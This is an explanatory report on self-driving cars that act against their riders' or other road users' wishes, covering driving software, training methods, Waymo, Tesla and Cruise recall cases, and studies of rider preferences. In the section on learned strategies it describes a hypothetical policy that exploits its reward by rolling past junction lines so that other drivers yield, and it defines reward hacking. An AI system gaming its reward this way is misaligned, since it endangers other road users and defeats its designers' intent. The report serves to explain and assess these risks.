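# Self-driving cars that act against their riders' wishes, and the risks of unusual learned driving

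## How a self-driving car decides what to do, and who may object

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for part or all of a trip. Andrei Nedelea described one such trip in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* in November 2026. Sawyer Merritt was in a Tesla whose screen showed the parking space the software had picked. He tapped another space and nothing happened, so he switched to manual driving, selected the space he preferred and turned the software back on. The car then parked there.

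The stakes were low with that parking space, but even at much higher speeds, the software can do things people would not have chosen. Robotaxis (taxis that drive with nobody at the wheel) entered closed freeway construction zones, which led to the recall CBS News covered in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1920s, when experimenters steered cars by radio. Carnegie Mellon University and Mercedes-Benz ran research vehicles in the 1980s. In 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, became the first company to offer rides in driverless taxis. Its cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla sells driving software to the owners of its cars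 and runs a smaller robotaxi service. The British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are developing their own systems.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, on a street with one lane each way. A cyclist is riding between them, and another car is approaching from the opposite direction.

A self-driving car's decisions start with its sensors. Waymo uses cameras, which pick up colours and the text on signs; lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects; and radar, which measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's cars also use a detailed stored map as another input, so the onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

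Perception turns the raw signals into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a slow-moving cyclist and an oncoming car. Prediction then estimates what each is likely to do. The van will probably stay put, the cyclist will probably swing out to get round it, and the oncoming driver may or may not slow down to make room. The software uses these forecasts to compare possible paths. The self-driving car could wait behind the van, pull out at once, or let the oncoming car go by and then follow the cyclist through. Finally, control converts the chosen path into a steering angle and an amount of braking or acceleration. These steps repeat many times a second, so the software can switch from pulling out to waiting before the car has moved far.

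The driving policy is the part of the software that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. Many objections to self-driving cars start with the policy, because a car can perceive everything correctly and still have several defensible options. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the example of braking for an obstacle. The car can brake early, which is smoother but can be too slow, or keep its speed and brake late, which can be uncomfortable. The right balance depends on the car's speed and the situation.

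### Separate modules and end-to-end training

For years the industry built the chain as separate programs. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the standard approach in 2017 was to split driving into perception, planning, mapping and control and to engineer most of it by hand. Tesla took the same approach, Fortune (2025) reported, when Wayve was already feeding raw sensor data into a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

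Hand-built modules make errors easier to trace. If the car fails to slow for the cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the perception module's list of objects. Elluswamy concedes that Tesla used modules because they were so much easier to debug, but he gives several reasons for dropping them. The hand-over between perception and planning loses information, since a list of objects leaves out how uncertain each detection was. Separate programs can also take an unpredictable time to produce an answer, whereas a single network's delay is predictable, which matters in a car that has to react in real time. Programmers also have to assign a number to how bad every undesirable thing is. One of his clips shows a Tesla moving into the oncoming lane of an empty road to avoid a puddle. A programmer who wanted that behaviour would have to choose one number for driving through a puddle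 and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the two numbers would have to produce the right decision on every road.

Tesla's replacement is a single network that turns video into the next steering and acceleration command. Elluswamy estimates that half a minute of input from the car's seven or eight cameras, together with the route and the car's own motion, could amount to two billion tokens (the units of data a network processes), which the network must reduce to about two. It no longer has to list vehicles and road edges first. Engineers can still prompt it for that list or for a plain-language explanation of its actions, but Elluswamy describes these outputs as auxiliary, and only the control commands move the car.

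Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three learned components and a separate validation layer. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. A slower one, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside lanes that are technically clear. A decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. So when a Waymo stops for no visible reason, the rider can't tell whether the stop came from the driving policy or from the validation layer overruling it.

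Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, points out that "end to end" refers to a way of training. When the final driving decision is wrong, a correction flows back through every part of the network, whether it has one part or three. By that definition, Waymo's system is also end-to-end. Waymo does reject the "pure" version, which has nothing between pixels and steering that an engineer can inspect.

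As of August 2026, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi were building systems in which one network goes from sensor data to steering, and Waymo was not, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, which each have something to sell. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with a long head start. Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down the modules in their systems, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. The companies' systems probably differ less than their marketing implies. All four use a learned policy, which in this report means a driving policy whose behaviour comes from training a neural network and not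 from hand-written rules. The companies mostly do not say how much hand-written code remains around that policy or which manoeuvres the code governs.

### How a policy learns to drive

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set out its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The training data are pairs: a situation *s* and the action *a* that a human driver took in it. Training adjusts the network's numbers, written θ, to make the following average as small as possible:

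$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here π is the policy, *N* is the number of recorded pairs, and ℓ penalizes the difference between what the policy would do and what the human did. If the human turned the wheel by four degrees and the policy would have turned it by six, a squared-error penalty gives 4 for that pair. Safety and comfort enter only through how the recorded humans drove, because the formula has no term for either.

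Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making behaviour that earns a high reward more likely next time. The reward is calculated by a formula called the reward function, which might add points for each metre of progress, subtract a few for harsh braking and subtract a great many for a collision. Because the trials include crashes, they take place in simulation, and the simulated traffic has to react to the car. Waymo compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but don't react to the car being trained.

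Companies combine the two methods. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers and now also trains its driving software with rewards and penalties in a simulator. Elluswamy describes training on data from Tesla customers' cars and presents the company's video simulator as a tool for reinforcement learning. Neither account links a particular manoeuvre on the road to a particular kind of training.

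In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the other road users in the simulation are copies of the same policy. Every vehicle in the van scene except the cyclist's bike would then run the same network, and the traffic would change each time the policy changed. Designers who want the policy to stay close to ordinary driving can pull it towards a human anchor, a model fitted to human driving, during reinforcement learning. One way is to deduct points whenever the policy's choices drift from those the model predicts a person would make.

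A reward loophole is a way to score well under the reward function while defeating its purpose. Researchers also call this reward hacking. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it later encounters, such as when a policy trained only in Arizona has to handle snow.

Researchers also need terms for assessing the resulting driving. Surprise measures how unexpected a manoeuvre is, given what an observer predicted. If the observer thought it 99 per cent likely that the car would wait behind the van, pulling out scores high. A surprising manoeuvre is not necessarily a bad one, so to judge its quality analysts can compare it with what a reference driver, a model of a competent human, would have done in the same situation. An at-fault collision is one that a stated rule attributes to the car under study, so the count depends on the rule. For example,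 a rule might assign fault for every rear-end collision to the car behind.

### Who can take over, and who may object

Merritt got his parking space because he was sitting behind a steering wheel that he was allowed to use. His car had a supervised system, which is software that drives while a human in the driver's seat watches and takes over when needed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls this Level 2, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the human to remain "fully and continuously engaged". Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that owners are always responsible for the car's speed and control, and that pressing the brake or steering by hand switches the software off.

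In a driverless car, nobody aboard is responsible for driving. The main example is Waymo's robotaxis, which belong to Level 4, where NHTSA counts everyone aboard as a passenger. (A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can call on the human to take over.) Passengers have little control. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, riders can tap a button to end the trip early, after which the car looks for a safe place to stop, and they can call a support agent. They may not touch the driving controls. If a rider grabs the wheel anyway, the car should stop and alert support, according to InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge': Waymo Passenger Reaches For The Jaguar Steering Wheel Mid-Ride*.

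A brand name does not show whether a car is supervised or driverless. Tesla's driverless taxis were already running an early build of version 15 by July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载*, 2026), and in November early-access owners were getting version 15 as a supervised system. An owner can cancel an unwelcome manoeuvre by touching the brake, but a taxi passenger has to sit through it.

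Besides riders, other road users, the operating company and the regulator may object to what a car does. Other road users never agreed to anything and have no button in the car to press. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two stationary Waymos and eventually called the police. The operating company chooses the training data and the reward function, wants satisfied customers, and bears the cost when a car crashes or blocks a street. The regulator looks for defects across a whole fleet and can have the cars recalled.

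These wishes often conflict in ordinary traffic. When the car is behind the stopped van, the rider may want it to pull out now, while the cyclist wants it to hang back and the oncoming driver expects it to keep to its own side. The company might prefer that the car wait, but only until the drivers queueing behind it start to complain. Whatever the car does goes against somebody's wishes, so an objection does not by itself prove a fault.

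### Errors, trade-offs and learned strategies

It helps to sort unwanted acts by where they come from. The examples that follow are invented.

An error occurs when the car misjudges the scene. For example, the software mistakes a picture of a stop sign on a lorry's rear doors for a real sign, and the car brakes in moving traffic. Nobody, including the company, wanted the car to brake there, and it wouldn't have done so if it had read the scene correctly.

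In a trade-off, the designers accepted that the car would sometimes act against the rider's wishes. For example, a robotaxi drives past the rider's front door in the rain and stops 150 metres further on because the company has decided that its cars will not stop in a bus lane. The rider is annoyed, but the software has worked as intended. To fix the problem, the company would have to change its decision, and bus passengers might not welcome that.

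A learned strategy is behaviour that training produced without anyone asking for it. Suppose a policy earns reward in simulation for getting through junctions quickly. Over millions of attempts, it learns to roll a metre past the line whenever there is cross traffic, because the simulated drivers brake when it does. No engineer wrote a rule for this, and no designer approved it. Better sensors would not remove the habit, because the car isn't misreading anything.

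A behaviour can move from one category to another. Once engineers notice the rolling start and release the software anyway, it becomes a trade-off they have accepted. Tesla's puddle manoeuvre has a roughly similar history. Elluswamy says it came from training rather than explicit code, and Tesla now presents it as an example of good driving.

An error, a design choice and a learned behaviour can look identical to a bystander. If a driverless car creeps over the line at a junction, it may have misplaced the line by a metre, its designers may have made it creep forward for a view past parked cars, or it may have learned in training that other drivers give way. Telling these apart requires the car's record of what it perceived, the company's design decisions and the policy's training history, and outsiders seldom have any of them.

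Crash reports fill little of the gap. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the written narrative of a crash, the version of the driving software, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. Companies also have to report only crashes, so they need not report a car that creeps over the line without hitting anything.

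## Cases in which cars acted against their riders or other road users

Recall reports explain why a car drove wrongly better than crash reports do. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States has to send NHTSA a description of the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The manufacturer writes the description, so it contains what the company knows and is willing to publish. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually new software, which Waymo installs itself because it owns its fleet.

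### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a driverless Waymo in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and entered a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered an active freeway construction zone. Waymo gave this chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

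Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101 in one of the Bay Area cars when it reached the roadworks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026). The car first tried to merge into other lanes. Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". It then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his fiancé had feared for their lives, and he took an Uber home.

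Slade, the patrol officer and Waymo would all have kept the car out of the closed lanes, but neither the passenger nor the officer could stop it quickly. Ending the trip early might not have helped, because a closed freeway lane full of equipment may not have a safe place to stop.

Waymo says the cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A car that fails to recognize a construction zone treats the closed lane as open. A car with the wrong priorities may detect the cones and still drive between them, because its software treats something else, such as a lorry merging from the side, as the greater danger. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognize the closures, but for the Bay Area it gives both explanations and doesn't say which applies to which car. Slade's description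 of merging lanes fits the wrong-priorities explanation, though a passenger can't see what the software detected.

Waymo's remedy is further evidence that the priorities were wrong. When Waymo first filed the report on 17 June, it promised only general improvements in and around construction zones. In the 2 July version, it added that the new software recognizes the zones better, gives them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo would have had little reason to change the weighting if the cars had only missed the cones. But the company left the form's field for the cause empty, and it does not say whether an engineer had set the old priorities or training had produced them.

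After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures to improve how the cars noticed and responded to closures. Those measures were not enough to prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

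The update also changed how cars that may be in a construction zone respond to emergency vehicles, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one. Waymo does not mention Slade's ride in the report, but both changes would matter to a passenger in his position. The company called construction zones "an area of improvement" in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) and stressed that it had restricted freeway service voluntarily. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that one rider who had expected to die was offered three free rides.

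Better data could prevent some of these incidents by warning cars about closures before they reach the cones. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 San Francisco that transport agencies already feed information about highway works into data exchanges that connect to vehicles. That would have been most relevant in Phoenix, where the agencies had planned the closures, and would help less when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

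### Stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus displaying these signals must stop and stay stopped.

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. In the earliest case Waymo has identified, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus while children were getting off, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In one Austin case a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety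 Violations* (2026).

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents. The district wanted more than a software fix, and asked Waymo to take its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to.

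#### How a courtesy to buses became a violation

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. That design is reasonable, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. It had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

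In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for avoiding obstruction then took over, and the car drove past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

Suppose the software predicts that the bus is about to pull away when it is in fact still loading. A Waymo stopped nearby then counts as an obstacle, and the courtesy feature favors driving on. Neither that feature nor the new prediction method was meant to send cars past stop arms. The problem came from combining them, so testing either one alone could easily have missed it.

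The case shows how one software change can alter the effect of an older feature. It is not evidence that a car learned on its own to pass school buses, because Waymo does not say whether it changed the predictions by retraining a neural network or by rewriting code.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release an update outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the software from prioritising getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

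#### Incidents after the fix

Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The same article reported that the Austin district complained of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to stay off the roads in the mornings and afternoons of school days.

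The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has reconstructed one of the January incidents. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights on and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

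The Waymo then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The car, which had correctly stopped at first, resumed its trip and passed the bus while the arms were still out.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The November update addressed software that wrongly calculated that the car was in a bus's way, but it could not stop a remote worker from misreading a scene. An incident after the update therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the old defect survived. It still shows that Waymo had not solved the larger problem, because a car that passes the bus poses the same danger to children waiting at the kerb whether software or a person sent it.

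Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Three passed after the Waymo had stopped, another passed before the agent answered, and the fifth followed the Waymo. This gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, who also break this law. But one stop can't establish which group breaks it more often, and the fifth driver may have taken the Waymo's departure as a sign that it was all right to go. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

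#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. These cars use Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026) and make up nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

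NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. This is hard to interpret without more numbers. Waymo had distributed the faulty release widely only in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before and 11 in the year after, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have dropped from five to about one. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. To compare the two periods, they would also need to know how many school buses the cars met in each.

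Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This also leaves room for doubt, because schools are closed for a good part of that period and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The first incident in Waymo's own chronology, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Still, the city's school buses have cameras on their stop arms, so a long run without citations would be hard to explain if nothing had improved.

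NHTSA replaced its original investigation with the query, which was still open in November 2026. The agency intends to find out what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. It has not concluded that the remedy failed, but if it does, it could press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

### Flood water and a car under attack

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross on a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down but drove in anyway. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars and states that driving into such water can lead to a loss of control. A passenger would presumably have wanted the car to stop or turn back.

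The software had detected the water, so better cameras alone would not have kept the car out. It slowed the car instead of stopping it, and Waymo has not explained why. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. These measures were a workaround, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy as of the report dated 6 May.

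A driverless car can also fail its passengers by not moving. On 17 March 2026 The New York Times reported on riders trapped in a driverless car while people attacked it. A human taxi driver might edge forward through a gap or reverse away, but passengers in a driverless taxi can't. A car that gives way to everyone in its path can be very easy to trap. A company that trained its cars to push through hostile crowds would have to be confident that they would never push through a harmless one.

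### Traffic violations by Tesla's supervised system

On 9 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, the company's supervised system. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report carried in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Cars using the software had run red lights and moved into lanes against the direction of traffic. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, and four of those collisions caused injuries.

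Some owners complained that the software failed to identify traffic lights correctly or that the car did not stop fully at red ones, and that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem. NHTSA also planned to look at how the cars behave at railway crossings. Tesla did not comment at the time, though it released a software update that week. Xinhua did not say whether the update addressed the violations.

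These reports are harder to interpret than Waymo's, because in each one the software did something and a human did not override it in time. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly at hundreds of red lights may need a second or two to realize that it won't stop at this one, and by then the car may already be in the junction.

A supervised Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign at a quiet crossroads in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data show its driver-assistance software was on, but this does not establish why the car failed to stop.

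The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA gathers evidence before deciding whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The dispute over the 2.88 million cars was still going on nearly a year later, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

In October 2026, regulators were also examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). If they do, possible causes range from a missed sign to a speed setting that the company chose.

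### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

The best-known case of a driverless car making a bad situation worse happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

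Anyone at the scene would have wanted the car to stay where it was. Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore ordered the car to pull over. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision because it gets a damaged car out of traffic, and it would have suited a side impact, but it was a terrible response to this crash.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. California had already suspended its driverless permits, partly because, according to regulators, Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

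### Errors, trade-offs or learned strategies?

The table groups the cases by the kind of unwanted act, based on the published evidence. If there is too little evidence to tell which kind a case is, the table lists its cause as not public.

| Case | Kind of act | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Error | Why the software did not recognize the closures |
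| Waymo, Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Error, wrong priorities or both | Where the priorities came from |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Error that triggered a deliberate feature | Whether the new prediction method was learned |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | Error by a remote worker | Why the worker answered "No" |
| Waymo, other school bus incidents after the fix | Cause not public | Whether the original defect persists |
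| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Cause not public | Why the car slowed but did not stop |
| Riders trapped in a car under attack, reported March 2026 | Cause not public, possibly a trade-off | Which rule or prediction kept the car there |
| Tesla, red lights and wrong-way lanes | Cause not public | Whether the software missed the signals or responded wrongly to them |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, October 2023 | Error that triggered a deliberate feature | Whether the misclassification came from learned software |

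The Bay Area case is the hardest to classify. If a car detected the cones and still ranked merging traffic as the greater danger, it had not simply misread the scene. Waymo calls that ranking inappropriate, so the company did not endorse the trade-off. The ranking may have come from a number an engineer chose badly, or it may have emerged from training, in which case the manoeuvre would be a learned strategy.

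None of these cases is a clear trade-off like Waymo's decision to make its cars drive more assertively. The school bus and Cruise cases come closest, because the designers had programmed the cars to clear the way for buses and to pull over after certain crashes. But they wanted those responses in other situations, and accepting that a robotaxi will sometimes inconvenience its passengers does not mean accepting that it will pass a school bus's stop arm.

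No source attributes any of these acts to a learned strategy. This is only weak evidence that learned strategies are rare, because a company can describe a defect and its remedy to NHTSA without disclosing whether the behaviour came from code or training. Even Waymo's school bus report, the most informative of the recall filings, omits the origin of the faulty predictions.

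## What riders want, and how much say they have

People are poor judges of how they like to be driven, which makes it harder to tell whether a car has acted against its rider's wishes. In simulators, most people choose a car that drives more cautiously than they do, often believing that it drives just like them.

### How people like to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. At a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They weren't told that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the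 recordings because people in a pilot study had recognized their own jerky braking.

To compare the styles, the team gave each drive a defensiveness score. They measured features such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the top speed in a turn. They put these on a common scale, so that metres and seconds could be averaged, and reversed the sign wherever a high value meant aggressive driving. The score *D* is the mean of the *K* rescaled features *z*:

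$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. Overall, the preferred styles scored significantly higher for defensiveness than the participants' own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style was closest. One participant said a car had left more room than they would have, but the car was replaying that participant's own driving.

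The sample was small, with only fifteen students, and the significance test treats about 60 ratings as independent even though each student gave several. The effect was clear in only two of the four tasks. In another, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, participants on average chose bolder driving than their own.

Newer studies mostly support the main finding. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) used a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a moving platform. Fourteen people drove it along a simulated motorway, then let the automation drive and adjusted its style on a screen until they were comfortable. The automated driving was slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps and a more central position in the lane. Some of these differences may reflect the software more than people's preferences,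 because the screen had no setting for lane position and a computer can hold the middle of a lane more steadily than most drivers.

The preference for larger gaps has better support. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen distance from the car ahead. Their 28 participants generally wanted the system to keep a larger gap than they kept when driving themselves, and felt less safe when the available settings did not match their preference.

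Passengers also care about how a car brakes. Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, had a real automated car carry 41 people on a test track and brake at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres per second squared. The passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but they accepted the hardest one when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 64 metres to stop at the gentlest rate and about 28 metres at the hardest. To brake gently, it has to detect the hazard and start slowing much earlier.

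*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people rated their comfort continuously during automated drives. A pedestrian caused the worst discomfort of the experiment when the car drove more dynamically, but made no difference to the lowest comfort ratings when it drove calmly. Some participants said that watching the calm car brake in good time had increased their trust.

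Riders in a simulator, however, don't face the pressures of a real trip, such as having a train to catch. For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 30 first-time passengers on 40-minute rides through Guangzhou in driverless cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Every two minutes, they asked the passengers how much they trusted the car. Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed level for two and fluctuated for the other 16. Passengers most often attributed rises in trust to cautious, smooth driving and falls to unexpected behavior, such as a lane change that made no sense to them.

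Most comments on the cautious style were favourable, but one passenger called it "stupid" when the car waited behind a stopped vehicle instead of changing lanes. Another said the caution might put them off using a driverless car when they were in a hurry. The rides took place outside rush hour and the passengers had nowhere to be, so the study probably understates how much impatience a cautious car causes.

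Regular users complain more. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. One remembered a car that kept letting others go first and stood still for more than 30 minutes. Others said drivers cut in front of robotaxis because they know the robotaxis will yield, which makes them brake hard repeatedly. Leaving generous gaps, which should make the ride smoother, can therefore make it rougher. One man wanted a choice of driving modes, with a faster one for when he was late and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers.

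These results are a problem for a company that wants to please its customers by copying their driving. Recordings show how customers drive, but in most of these studies people want to be driven differently. Asking customers directly is not much better if they can't recognize their own style, and the same person's preference may change depending on how soon their next appointment is.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

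Riders' wishes conflict most sharply with other people's when someone is going to get hurt. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about crashes in which a self-driving car must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of lives saved mattered. In a survey of 451 people, average approval was only 23 per cent when sacrificing the passenger would save a single pedestrian.

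Bonnefon and colleagues then asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Respondents rated sacrificing the passengers as moral on balance, even with a relative in the car. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

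This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. Governments often solve such dilemmas with a rule for everybody, such as vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. But in a survey of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

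Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary and still do harm. If self-driving cars prevent most ordinary crashes, a rule that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents in these rare dilemmas. That argument depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers and on people acting as they said they would in the survey. The respondents earned 25 cents for answering questions about a product they could not yet buy, and the researchers warn that such early attitudes may not last.

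The surveys also assumed that the car knows exactly who will die. In ordinary traffic the software deals with small risks, and the same conflict appears in a milder form. If a robotaxi behind the stopped delivery van pulls out close to the cyclist, the passenger gains a few seconds and the cyclist bears most of the added risk. Passengers might well approve of cars that give cyclists plenty of room but still book the service that gets them there sooner.

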